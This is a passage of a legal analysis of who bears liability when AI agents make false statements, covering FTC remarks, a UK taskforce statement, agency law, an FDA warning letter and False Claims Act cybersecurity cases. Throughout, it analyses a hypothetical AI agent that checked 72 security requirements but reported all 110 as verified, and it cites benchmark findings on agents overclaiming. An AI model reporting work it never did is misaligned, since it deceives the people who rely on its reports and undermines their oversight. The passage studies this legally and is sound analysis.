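Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, made a similar argument at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. When someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, Ferguson said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson also saw describing agents in human terms as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He wanted to enforce existing consumer protection and product liability law before considering anything new.

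The remark best fits an agent that follows its instructions. An agent that makes 72 checks and reports 110 has not followed them, and unlike a hammer, it reports on its own work. Ferguson's conclusion can still hold, since a company is responsible for choosing an unreliable tool and for trusting its output. But the company's liability then depends on how carefully it chose and supervised the agent, as Rivers also concluded. Holding the company liable is easier under consumer protection law than under most other law, because the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

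Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, a columnist, infers that this creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task, what the agent had permission to do and what limits applied. But Ferguson was speaking at an event, and his remarks are not a rule. Companies may want such logs anyway to show what they authorised, though the logs would also preserve proof of every overclaim that nobody noticed.

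Laws that require intent are harder to apply to agents. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony from the following week by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown. Ohm agreed that agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but thought hacking laws were poorly equipped to deal with those actions. The main federal hacking statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and calling the software a tool does not show that anyone intended the access.

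### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers these questions in more detail. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body with government support, published this legal statement of about 130 pages on 7 July 2026. The taskforce is chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. The statement deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately.

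The statement does not bind courts and, as the law firm Mills & Reeve notes, warns against relying on it for "any particular circumstances". It may still be influential, because English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier work on cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court Chambers.

Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, pay for another person's wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains the drafters' reasoning that an employer cannot be vicariously liable for an AI, because the other person must be liable first and an AI has no legal personality. The employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who used the AI carelessly. It may also owe a duty that it cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. In that case it will probably be liable for harm the AI causes even if using the AI was reasonable.

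A different test applies to false statements. A business may be liable for negligent misstatement (the English counterpart of Moffatt's claim) or for deceit if it "adopted, authorised or held out" the AI's statement as its own, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). This test resembles Rivers's reasoning but is stricter. Rivers found it enough that the chatbot was part of the company's website, whereas the English test requires the business to have done something to make the statement its own. Signing an attestation should easily meet that requirement, but an employee forwarding an agent's draft with the note "unchecked" might not.

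Adoption establishes only whose statement it was. In English law, a claim for negligent misstatement generally also requires that the business took responsibility for the statement's accuracy and that the claimant reasonably relied on it. Deceit requires dishonesty, meaning that the person making the statement knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. According to New Law Journal, Mary Young, a lawyer at the firm Kingsley Napley, thinks fraudulent intent remains hard to prove when an AI system produced the error. If an officer sincerely believed the agent's report, the officer was at most careless, which is not enough for deceit.

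Not reading what its AI agents write gives a business limited protection in defamation and makes its position worse in negligence. In defamation, the drafters think a company is more likely to count as the publisher of an AI's words if someone reviewed them first, or if the company deliberately used the AI to publish statements in the course of business. In negligence, SCL lists failure to supervise or verify an AI's output among the drafters' examples of how professionals may become liable.

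The person who relied on the statement can be careless too. Under the drafters' analysis, a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing it is hazardous should expect a court to reduce the damages. By the same reasoning, a customer who knew an agent had prepared a report, and had seen that agent report checks it never ran, might recover only part of its loss.

### Whether agency law fits AI agents

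The law of agency has governed people who act for others for centuries, and it often makes a principal (the person for whom the agent acts) liable for an agent's false statements. If AI agents were agents in this legal sense, courts would already have most of the rules they need.

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) that AI agents are not agents in the legal sense. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, agency arises when a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and software cannot agree to anything. Desai and Riedl also worry that treating software as a legal agent could lead to legal personality, then to rights, and eventually to companies using their software as a shield against liability. They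 cite Air Canada's argument as an early attempt to do this.

Desai and Riedl would instead have engineers use agency law as a specification. A human assistant who has to get an urgent document to another city by morning may choose an expensive courier, because he or she can reasonably believe the boss would approve. Agency law calls this implied authority, and its duties of loyalty and care guide the agent when instructions don't cover a situation. Desai and Riedl want developers to train those duties into AI agents and to rely on the interfaces between programs to limit what agents can do.

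Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also doubts that agency law is enough on its own, but is less confident about the engineering. Kolt uses agency law and economics to identify the problems, which include agents knowing more than their principals and having discretion over how to act. An overclaim is a clear example of the first. Kolt thinks the traditional remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail against agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which work at great speed and scale.

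Desai and Riedl reply that software can be easier to monitor than people. On completion claims their argument is stronger, at least in principle, because an agent's execution log records every file it opened, and no human employee leaves such a full record. Kolt's concern about scale still applies if a company runs thousands of agents and nobody reads the logs.

Gervais and Nay are more willing to use existing doctrine. They would let courts attribute an agent's intentional conduct to the business behind it, and they propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. They say some doctrines already provide for attribution, including respondeat superior, the American name for an employer's vicarious liability. The UK drafters rule out that route. The disagreement may not matter much for careless statements, because a court can treat the statement as the company's own,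 as Rivers did. But it matters a great deal for fraud. On Gervais and Nay's approach, a company could in theory be liable for an intentional falsehood that no human there knew about, whereas on the UK approach a claimant has to find a dishonest person.

A practical objection to comparing AI agents with human agents is that only humans can be held personally responsible. An employee who lies to a customer is usually liable alongside the employer, and can lose their job, pay damages or give evidence about what happened. An AI agent can do none of this, so the whole loss falls on the people and companies around it, and the threat of liability cannot make the agent itself more careful. This changes little for compensation, since claimants generally pursue the employer anyway because it has the money. It affects deterrence more, because if the employer does not supervise the agent, no employee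 will check the agent's statements out of fear of personal liability.

### The contractor with 110 requirements

The contractor whose agent checked 72 requirements and reported a score of 110 could not escape liability by saying that the agent wrote the report. The customer received only the score and a signed affirmation, and the contractor adopted both as its own statements by signing and filing them. If the customer sued for negligent misrepresentation on Rivers's reasoning, it could argue that a supplier owes a duty of care to the customer whose contract it is trying to win, and that a score of 110 was misleading when nobody had gathered evidence on 38 of the requirements. It could show carelessness from the log that nobody opened, and its own reliance was reasonable because it had no access to that log. Loss would be harder to prove, because Moffatt could claim the difference between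 two fares, but a customer whose files are still safe may have no loss to claim. To prove deceit on the UK drafters' approach, the customer would also need to show that someone at the contractor knew about the missing checks, or signed without caring whether anyone had done them.

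## The drug maker that relied on an AI agent for compliance

Anyone who sues over a false report usually has to prove that it was false and that relying on it harmed them. A regulator can avoid having to prove either by requiring businesses to review certain documents before using them and acting against those that skip the review. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied such a rule to documents that AI agents had written for a drug maker in Michigan.

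### What the inspectors found

FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, from 28 to 30 October 2025. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA's warning letter to the owner dated 2 April, describes what they found. The owner had told the investigators that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and "master production or control records". A specification sets the standards a drug must meet, and a master record gives the instructions for making every batch, so an error in either can affect everything the company sells.

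The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without first doing process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process consistently produces drugs of the right quality. When they pointed this out, the owner claimed not to have known that the law required it, because the requirement had never appeared in the AI agent's output. The FDA redacted some words about the agent, probably including its name, from the public version of the letter as confidential commercial information.

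### The duty to review

American drug makers must follow regulations called Current Good Manufacturing Practice, or CGMP. Section 211.22, eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. Paragraph (c) also makes the unit responsible for "approving or rejecting all procedures or specifications" that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. A related section, eCFR's *Production record review*, requires the unit to review and approve production records before the company releases a batch.

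The FDA told Purolea that a company using AI to help create documents must review them to ensure that they are accurate and comply with CGMP. Purolea's failure to do so violated paragraph (c). The agency did not identify a mistake in any document the agents had written, and it did not need to, because leaving even a flawless specification unreviewed would have violated the rule.

BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) points out that the FDA needed no special rule about AI to reach this result. Paragraph (c) applies to every relevant procedure and specification, no matter who or what wrote the first draft. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), companies have moved from paper records to computer systems and now to AI under regulations that date back to the 1970s.

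The lack of process validation violated a separate regulation, section 211.100. The owner's explanation did not excuse the violation, and the FDA cited it as an example of "overreliance" on AI.

Neither violation required proof that a drug was defective, because the federal drug statute treats a drug as "adulterated" if the company's manufacturing methods do not conform to CGMP.

### What Purolea must do to restart production

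Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA sent the letter. If it resumes production and uses AI for CGMP work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This requirement is broader than paragraph (c) because it covers advice as well as procedures and specifications, so it would have covered whatever the agent told the owner about the law.

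The company must also notify the FDA before it restarts production and resolve all the problems the agency found. The FDA advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation and check that its corrections had worked. Purolea still had obligations after it stopped production because some of its drugs were on the market and had not expired. The FDA asked how the company would verify that those drugs met their specifications.

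None of these terms requires Purolea to give up AI, switch to a different agent or test the one it had.

### How much the letter establishes

An FDA warning letter notifies a company of the agency's findings and gives it a chance to respond, but it is not a judgment. Purolea had 15 working days to respond. If it did not correct the violations, the FDA could take further action, such as seizing its products or seeking an injunction. Purolea had already responded to the investigators' original observations, but the FDA found that response inadequate because it came without supporting documents.

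AI was only a small part of the case. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility. Purolea had released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes, had not adequately tested its ingredients, and sold remedies for shingles and genital herpes that the FDA had never approved. Quality Digest argues that these are the real problems and that everything about AI in the letter is "downstream of them".

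The inspection record gives this view some support. Global Key Solutions' *FDA Inspection 1289272*, a vendor's copy of the FDA's data, lists six violations from the visit. They include a violation of paragraph (d) of section 211.22, on written procedures, but none of paragraph (c). The FDA may therefore have added the charge about unreviewed AI documents later, when it prepared the letter. By contrast, Outsourced Pharma (2026) overstates the role of AI when it calls AI misuse a "stand-alone" deficiency. The FDA did give the subject its own heading, but the rule Purolea broke would apply equally to a specification drafted by a consultant.

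Some commentary also makes stronger claims about the agent than the FDA did. The agent's only reported fault was an omission. The FDA did not accuse it of inventing anything or of claiming work it had not done, so this is not a case of overclaiming. The letter gives only the owner's account of the omission and does not mention what the owner had asked the agent or whether investigators read the exchange.

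Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), called the agent-written documents "completely inaccurate", but the FDA never alleged that they were. Quality Magazine refers to the "unvalidated use of AI", but the validation that the FDA found missing was of Purolea's manufacturing process and its suppliers' tests. Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI—and the Consequences* presents "The AI never told us it was required" as a direct quotation from the owner, but the FDA only paraphrased the owner's answer.

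The letter seems to be the first of its kind. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). But the earlier ones dealt with whether an AI system was a medical device that the FDA should regulate, as Morgan Lewis explains in *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*.

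No later FDA letter appears to have repeated the charge by early December 2026. Searches for one now need to include both "AI" and "super intelligence", the term the agency adopted in its official correspondence in November, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward*. The FDA's drug centre plans to issue guidance on AI and quality in drug manufacturing, and in July it added a document on software assurance for AI-based systems to its planned guidance, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). The centre is not obliged to publish either. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Guidance 2026* (2026) still described the manufacturing guidance as upcoming in late October.

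### A duty that stays with the company

The FDA lets a drug maker delegate the writing of a document but not the responsibility for approving it. Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty. The FDA treats outside contractors similarly, as "extensions of the manufacturer", and it told Purolea's owner that the company was responsible for the quality of its drugs regardless of any agreement with a contract facility. The case for holding the manufacturer responsible is clearer with an AI agent than with a contractor, since the FDA can't inspect an agent or send it a warning letter.

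Most questions a court would ask about a false certification do not arise under this rule. The FDA does not have to prove that the document was false, that anyone at the company knew of a problem, or that a customer relied on the document and lost money. The owner's ignorance might have defeated a fraud claim, but here it made the company look worse. Materiality still matters to a limited extent, because paragraph (c) covers only procedures and specifications that affect the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

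This makes the rule easy to enforce. An FDA investigator can ask who approved a specification and see whether the company has an answer, whereas the two sides in a lawsuit over an overclaim might argue about an execution log and call experts to explain why the model went wrong.

The rule also leaves the developer out. The FDA did not discuss who made Purolea's agent, how they advertised it or whether it was suitable for the job. Richardson guessed that it was an ordinary commercial product. If so, its developer may not have known that anyone was using it to write drug specifications, while Purolea knew what it was making and had a legal duty to learn the rules. That is a good reason to start with the drug maker. But if the same product fails to mention process validation to other small manufacturers, the FDA will have to find those manufacturers one at a time, and the letter puts no pressure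 on the developer to fix the product.

### When review becomes a formality

A company could nominally comply with this rule by having an employee approve whatever the agent writes. The FDA did not tell Purolea how long a review should take, what the reviewer should compare the document with or what record to keep. Requiring a human to clear "any output" could even encourage superficial review, because an agent can produce documents much faster than anyone can read them carefully. In the BioPharm International article, Pandey and Borshchenko suggest matching the effort to the risk, with far more scrutiny for a master production record than for an internal training outline.

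According to the letter, Purolea had to review the documents "to ensure they were accurate", so a signature alone would not have been enough. An obvious error in an approved procedure is good evidence that nobody checked it properly. But if the document is correct, an investigator can't tell from it whether the approval was careful.

The FDA does object to sham reviews when it discovers them. *Cosmobeauti Laboratories Manufacturing Inc* (2023), an FDA warning letter to a sunscreen maker, concerned such reviews, though it did not involve AI. The company's quality unit included the letter's recipient and a regulatory consultant, and the consultant told investigators that both of them had backdated review steps on production records. The FDA replied that companies must document such work when they do it, and questioned the validity of the records. The FDA had the consultant's admission in that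 case, but an employee who clicks "approve" on the right day without reading anything leaves no false date to find.

Pandey and Borshchenko recommend that companies keep the source material, the reviewer's checks and a history of changes, along with the final approval. Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant quoted by NutraIngredients, proposes testing whether staff can defend "the 'what and why'" of a document themselves. That test is harder to fake than records are, and Purolea's owner would have failed it.

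Even a conscientious reviewer has to know the subject. Someone who had never heard of process validation could have read every page the agent wrote without noticing that it was missing. As Richardson put it, nobody at the company knew enough "to know what AI is telling you is wrong". CGMP requires staff to have suitable education, training and experience (GovInfo, 2019). The duty to review is therefore partly a duty to employ someone competent, and a small company may have used an agent to avoid that expense.

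Another part of the Purolea letter offers a better model for completion claims. Purolea had relied on certificates of analysis, in which suppliers report test results for their ingredients. Such a certificate is much like an agent's report that it has tested something, because the reader can't tell from either document whether the tests took place. CGMP lets a manufacturer rely on a supplier's certificate only if it tests the ingredient's identity itself and periodically verifies that the supplier's results are reliable. The FDA found that Purolea had done neither adequately. The FDA did not extend this rule to AI agents, but the same combination of spot checks and periodic verification would catch false claims that careful reading can't.

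If a rule like paragraph (c) applied to the defence contractor with 110 requirements, someone with authority to reject the agent's report would have to review it before the officer signed. Filing the score without that review would be a violation even if the 38 unchecked controls all worked, or even if the agent had checked all 110. The agent's failure to mention the need for a review would not excuse the compliance lead. But a reviewer who read only the report would probably have approved it, because the agent claimed in it to have verified every requirement. To catch the false claim, the reviewer would have to open the execution log or ask for the evidence behind individual requirements.

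## False cybersecurity scores and the US False Claims Act

In October 2021, LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, told the Pentagon that it met all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, the security standard in the contractor example. Government assessors examined the company in February 2024 and gave it a score of −170 on a scale from −203 to 110. On 18 June 2026, the Justice Department announced that LOGZONE would pay $507,144 to settle claims under the False Claims Act, the main civil law against defrauding the federal government.

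Nothing in the case suggests that an AI agent prepared LOGZONE's score. But if a contractor's agent checked 72 requirements and reported 110, the contractor would file the same score in the same database, and the government would probably sue the contractor under the False Claims Act.

### Two contractors with false scores

LOGZONE worked for the Navy under two contracts at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. According to the Department of Justice's announcement, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*, the government alleged that from May 2021 to March 2025 the company lacked controls whose absence could lead to "significant exploitation" of its system or the theft of sensitive defence information. The department's *Settlement Agreement* records the self-assessed score of 110 and the $682,193 that the Navy had paid LOGZONE. The agreement labels half of the $507,144 settlement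 as restitution. That half, $253,572, is about 37% of what the Navy had paid. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) notes that the settlement contains no admission of liability, and the press release describes the claims as "allegations only".

The government's complaint was about invoices that LOGZONE allegedly submitted while knowing that it did not meet the contracts' security clause. The false score of 110 was less central to the case than the coverage implies, since the period in dispute began five months before LOGZONE filed it. The agreement does not identify who calculated the score or what that person believed, so it is little help in predicting how a court would treat an honest mistake.

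More is public about MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor that settled for $4.6 million in March 2025. It filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but it left the 104 in place until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. MORSECORP admitted these facts, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. Even if the company believed the score when it filed it, it kept the score on file for eleven months after the consultant said it was wrong. An officer who signed in good faith, later learned about the 38 missing checks and left the 110 in the database would be in a similar position.

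Cases like these are still a small part of the government's work under the Act. Baker Donelson's *Cybersecurity Compliance Remains a False Claims Act Risk Despite CMMC Phase II* counts nine cybersecurity settlements in the 2025 fiscal year, worth just over $52 million, or less than 1% of the $6.8 billion the government recovered. But they are becoming more common, and on 3 November 2026 the department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with LOGZONE Over Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2026).

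Georgia Tech's settlement comes closest to an overclaim. The university paid $875,000 in September 2025, after the government alleged that its score of 98 described a "fictitious" computing environment instead of any system that held defence information. If so, the fault lay in the assessment itself, as it would with an agent that reports checks it never ran.

### A false claim

The Act applies to anyone who knowingly presents a false claim to the government, causes someone else to present one, or makes a false statement that is material to one. A claim is a request for money, such as an invoice. The score in the database and the signed affirmation are statements that support the later invoices, not claims themselves. Subcontractors can also be liable, even though they send their invoices to another company. *CMMC Affirmation Trap* (Chopra, 2026) reports that a machining subcontractor in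 Illinois paid about $421,000 in December 2025 over poorly protected technical drawings.

The government can also argue that a false score won the contract, making every invoice under it a false claim. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1943 in a case about electrical contractors who had rigged their bids.

If some of the 38 controls that the agent skipped were missing, the contractor's score and affirmation were both false. If all 38 worked, the government would have to argue that the score was false because the contractor lacked evidence for it. LOGZONE and MORSECORP are no guide to that argument, since the government alleged in both cases that controls were missing.

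### Materiality after Escobar

Under the statute, a falsehood is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment or is capable of influencing it. The Supreme Court explained how strictly courts should apply this test in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). The case concerned a Massachusetts mental health clinic that had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, for work by staff who lacked the required qualifications and supervision. A teenager had died after treatment there. The Court also held that a bill can be false because of what it omits, at least when it makes specific statements about a service and the omission turns them into half-truths.

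But the Court called the materiality standard "demanding". A rule is not material just because the government labels it a condition of payment or could have refused to pay had it known of the violation. The government's actual practice matters more. If it pays a claim in full while knowing the claimant broke a rule, that is strong evidence that the rule was not material.

The government would have good evidence against the contractor. According to the Federal Register notice, where CMMC applies, contracting officers will not award or extend a contract without a passing assessment and a current affirmation. If the contractor had truthfully marked all 38 requirements "Not Met", it would have scored too low for even a conditional pass, possibly as low as −80, and would have lost the contract.

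The contractor could point to how the Pentagon has treated others. The Navy paid LOGZONE's invoices up to March 2025, thirteen months after Pentagon assessors had scored the company at −170. Had the case gone to trial, LOGZONE could have argued that these continued payments showed the score mattered little to the Navy. The government might have replied that the officials who approved the invoices had not seen the assessment, or that the Navy needed the work done while the company fixed its systems. The settlement left the point undecided.

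### What "knowingly" means

Under the definition in the U.S. Code (2010), which still applies, a person acts knowingly if they know the information is false, are deliberately ignorant of whether it is true, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government does not have to prove that anyone specifically intended to defraud it.

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the Act's knowledge requirement depends on what a defendant actually knew and believed when it submitted the claim. Pharmacies had reported their "usual and customary" drug prices to government health programmes without including the discounts they gave many customers. The Court rejected their argument that the phrase was ambiguous and could reasonably be read their way, whatever they themselves had believed.

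The Court also described the two lesser forms of knowledge. People are deliberately ignorant if they are aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoid finding out. They act with reckless disregard if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and submit it anyway. Both require some awareness of the risk, which protects a signer who sincerely trusted an agent. In a footnote, however, the Court left open whether the Act also covers a person who was unaware of a risk so obvious that anyone should have noticed it.

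### Damages, penalties and whistleblowers

A company that loses a False Claims Act case must normally pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025) gives the range as $14,308 to $28,619 per claim. These figures still apply because OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* cancelled the usual inflation increase. A court may reduce triple damages to double if the company reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully and did not know of any investigation.

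Suppose the contractor in the example sends 24 monthly invoices of $50,000 each, totaling $1.2 million, and a court finds all of them false. The amount the contractor owes depends on how much the government lost.

| Government's loss | Loss tripled | Total with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $343,392 to $686,856 |
| 10% of the price ($120,000) | $360,000 | $703,392 to $1,046,856 |
| The whole price ($1.2 million) | $3,600,000 | $3,943,392 to $4,286,856 |

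The government would argue for the bottom row, saying it would never have signed the contract had it known the truth. The contractor would answer that it delivered sound parts on time and that poor security reduced their value only slightly, if at all. In LOGZONE the parties settled on restitution of 37% of the price, but that figure is not a ruling on how to measure the loss.

The outcome in the top row is a real possibility. In *United States ex rel. Bunk v. Gosselin World Wide Moving* (2013), a moving company had submitted 9,136 invoices under a contract it obtained by falsely certifying that it had set its prices independently. The whistleblower sought no damages on that contract. The trial judge thought the minimum penalties, about $50 million, were unconstitutionally excessive and awarded nothing, but a federal appeals court ordered the company to pay $24 million, the amount the whistleblower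 had offered to accept. Penalties depend on the number of invoices, not their size, so if the contractor had billed weekly for the same work, its minimum penalties would have risen from about $343,000 to nearly $1.5 million.

Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, and the government investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The reward is between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented Kevin Berich in his suit against MORSECORP. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that Berich, the company's head of security, sued both the company and its chief executive. His share was $851,000.

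An execution log makes this kind of lawsuit easier to bring, because an IT employee can open the agent's log and count the missing checks in an afternoon. A whistleblower who suspects that a human colleague invented a test usually has to piece together what happened from emails and memories.

### The annual affirmation and the missing outside check

LOGZONE and MORSECORP filed their scores under older contract rules that did not require a senior officer to affirm them every year. CMMC added this annual affirmation, and the Affirming Official who makes it must be the person "responsible for ensuring" the company's compliance. Because a Level 2 self-assessment is valid for three years, one overstated claim by an AI agent could support three affirmations before anyone had to repeat the checks.

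Each affirmation also raises the question of what the official knew at that time. An official who trusted the agent in the first year might have read about its failures by the second. Chopra advises companies not to leave the affirmation to IT staff without verifying it, and says the official personally attests under penalty of law. The LOGZONE settlement released only the company and expressly preserved any claims against individuals.

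CMMC's other safeguard was outside assessment, which the Pentagon suspended in July 2026. An accompanying memo required contracting officers to remove the assessment requirement from new solicitations and existing contracts (Byte Back, 2026). The main reason was cost. The Pentagon had estimated that the assessments would affect about 76,000 businesses and cost each one between $104,670 and $117,768 (Pillsbury, *DoD CMMC Phase II*), or at least $8 billion in total for one round.

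The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors and so has an interest in their return, told the Pentagon that the defence industry had already tried self-assessment without success. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that contractors doubted their own self-assessed scores even as those scores reached a record high. The LOGZONE and MORSECORP cases also suggest that self-assessment is unreliable, but the government sues over the worst scores it finds, so these cases do not show how many other scores are wrong.

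The suspension does not relax the law on false scores. Baker Donelson points out that the Justice Department never needed outside assessments to sue, and the Pentagon can still send its own assessors, who caught LOGZONE. But an outside assessor would have asked the contractor for evidence on each of the 38 requirements before the government relied on its score. Without that assessor, the officer who signs may be the last person able to notice that the evidence does not exist.

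### Four signers and the same report

If several of the 38 unchecked controls were missing, and the score was therefore false in a way that would have mattered to the Pentagon, the contractor's liability depends on what its people knew.

Suppose first that the officer believed the agent, which had done well on smaller jobs, and that the report looked thorough and nobody at the company had reason to doubt it. Zuckerman Law's *Scienter Under the False Claims Act Does Not Require Proof* explains that an honest mistake ordinarily brings no liability under the Act. A federal appeals court also held in a 1999 decision, quoted by Alexi, that "mere negligence" is not enough. The officer might have been careless to sign based on one report, but after SuperValu the government would need evidence that someone recognised the risk.

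The government's case would be strong if the compliance lead had warned the officer that the same agent had invented checks on an earlier job. The officer would have known of a specific reason to doubt this report and could have resolved the doubt by having someone open the log. Signing anyway looks like reckless disregard, and telling the lead not to look would be deliberate ignorance. A vaguer warning, such as a line in the software's terms of use that AI can make mistakes, would help the government much less, because people see such lines everywhere and reasonably ignore most of them.

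The case is harder if the officer had read the published error rates. On OverclaimBench, most reports that disclosed no gap came from incomplete reviews. An officer who knew that and gave an agent a similarly long and repetitive job was arguably conscious of a substantial risk. The defence would argue that a benchmark measures other models on other tasks and proves nothing about this report. It would add that employers know some employees lie about their work, but it isn't considered reckless to trust an employee who has given no cause for suspicion.

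The government has the stronger argument if the rates were high, the officer's agent used one of the tested models, and checking was quick. A risk is harder to justify when a few minutes with the log would have removed it. A jury would still have to decide whether the officer connected the research with the document on the desk, and jurors could reasonably disagree. Awkwardly, the rule also makes an officer who reads nothing about AI's failings safer from liability than one who keeps up with the research.

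The last case is the officer who never looked at the log. Chopra sensibly warns clients that a contractor who signs without verifying compliance "may be accused of" reckless disregard, though proving reckless disregard is harder than alleging it. If the officer did not know that the log existed, or never thought to ask for it, failing to read it was probably no worse than negligent. If the officer suspected a problem and chose not to read the log for that reason, that was deliberate ignorance.

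A signer who does no checking and does not much care falls between those two. In *United States v. Krizek* (1997), a psychiatrist left the billing to others, who billed for long sessions without finding out how much time he had spent with each patient. He "failed utterly" to review the bills, and the claims for some days added up to implausibly long hours. The appeals court upheld a finding of reckless disregard. When Congress rewrote the Act in 1986, a Senate committee likewise wanted it to reach people who had "buried" their heads in the sand and failed to make "simple inquiries".

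Asking to see evidence for five of the 110 requirements is a simple inquiry. But unlike the psychiatrist's bills, an agent's false report usually looks plausible. It can include a finding for every requirement and read like a true one. The government's case would be stronger if the log recorded that the agent had finished 110 detailed checks in four minutes and the officer knew how long they had taken.

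### Whether a company knows what is in its agent's log

None of these signers had read the log, but the company owned it. If the company is treated as knowing what the log contains, it had actual knowledge that 38 checks were missing, and the officer's honesty is no defence. Otherwise, the company may escape liability even though the record of the missing checks was on its own server.

If a human analyst had invented the 38 checks, a court could probably have attributed the analyst's knowledge to the company, even if the officer was deceived. With an AI agent, there may be no person whose knowledge can be attributed, and no court has treated a model's internal state or a log entry as the business's knowledge. Gervais and Nay's proposal to attribute an agent's conduct to the business might let a court attribute the agent's knowledge as well, but the court would first have to decide that an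 AI agent can know something under a fraud statute.

The government might argue instead that a company knows everything its people know and its records contain, combined. Courts call a version of this idea collective knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about unreported cash withdrawals, an appeals court approved an instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. But the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to extend the idea to the False Claims Act in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). A contractor had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, and the trial judge let the jury combine what different employees knew. The appeals court threw out the verdict under the Act because doing so would impose triple damages for "loose constructive knowledge".

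A log differs from the scattered facts in that case because it contains the whole truth in one document. But the employees there each knew some of the facts, while nobody at the contractor knew anything about the 38 checks. A court that would not combine what several people knew is unlikely to find that the contractor had actual knowledge of what was in a file nobody had opened.

Singapore's highest court has come closer than any American court to deciding what a business knows through its software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault on Quoine's side, the program sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it, but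 no human at B2C2 had been watching when the trades went through.

The majority asked what the programmer knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set an extreme fallback price for when market data ran out, but not to exploit other people's mistakes, so B2C2 won its contract claim. The majority relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that given the same input, it would always do what its programmer had told it to do.

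No one would have programmed the language model to skip 38 checks. The contractor's employee who set up the agent may have expected it to do all 110, and engineers at the developer may have known that their model sometimes overclaims, but not that it had done so here. A court applying *Quoine* would therefore usually look to people who did not know the checks had been skipped. It would matter if someone at the contractor had set up the reporting template to mark every requirement "Met" whatever the agent found, because that person would know the reports were worthless before the agent had written any.

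Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. This test would favour the government against the contractor, because any reasonable compliance officer who read the log would see the gap. But the test is hard to reconcile with *SuperValu*, because it replaces the company's actual beliefs with those of an imagined reader. *Quoine* also concerned whether to undo some trades, and a court should want better proof before it awards triple damages for fraud.

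An unread log is better treated as evidence than as knowledge. It proves that the report was false, and it can help prove recklessness by showing how easily the signer could have found out. That changes once somebody reads it. If monitoring software detects the mismatch and emails the compliance lead, the company has a warning like the one MORSECORP received from its consultant, and every later invoice is riskier. The 30-day window for reduced damages should also start then. If it started when the log was created, it might close before anyone knew there was something to report.

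This gives companies a reason not to install the monitoring software. The rule against deliberate ignorance only partly addresses this, because it applies to people who avoid confirming a suspicion but not to those who make sure they never become suspicious.

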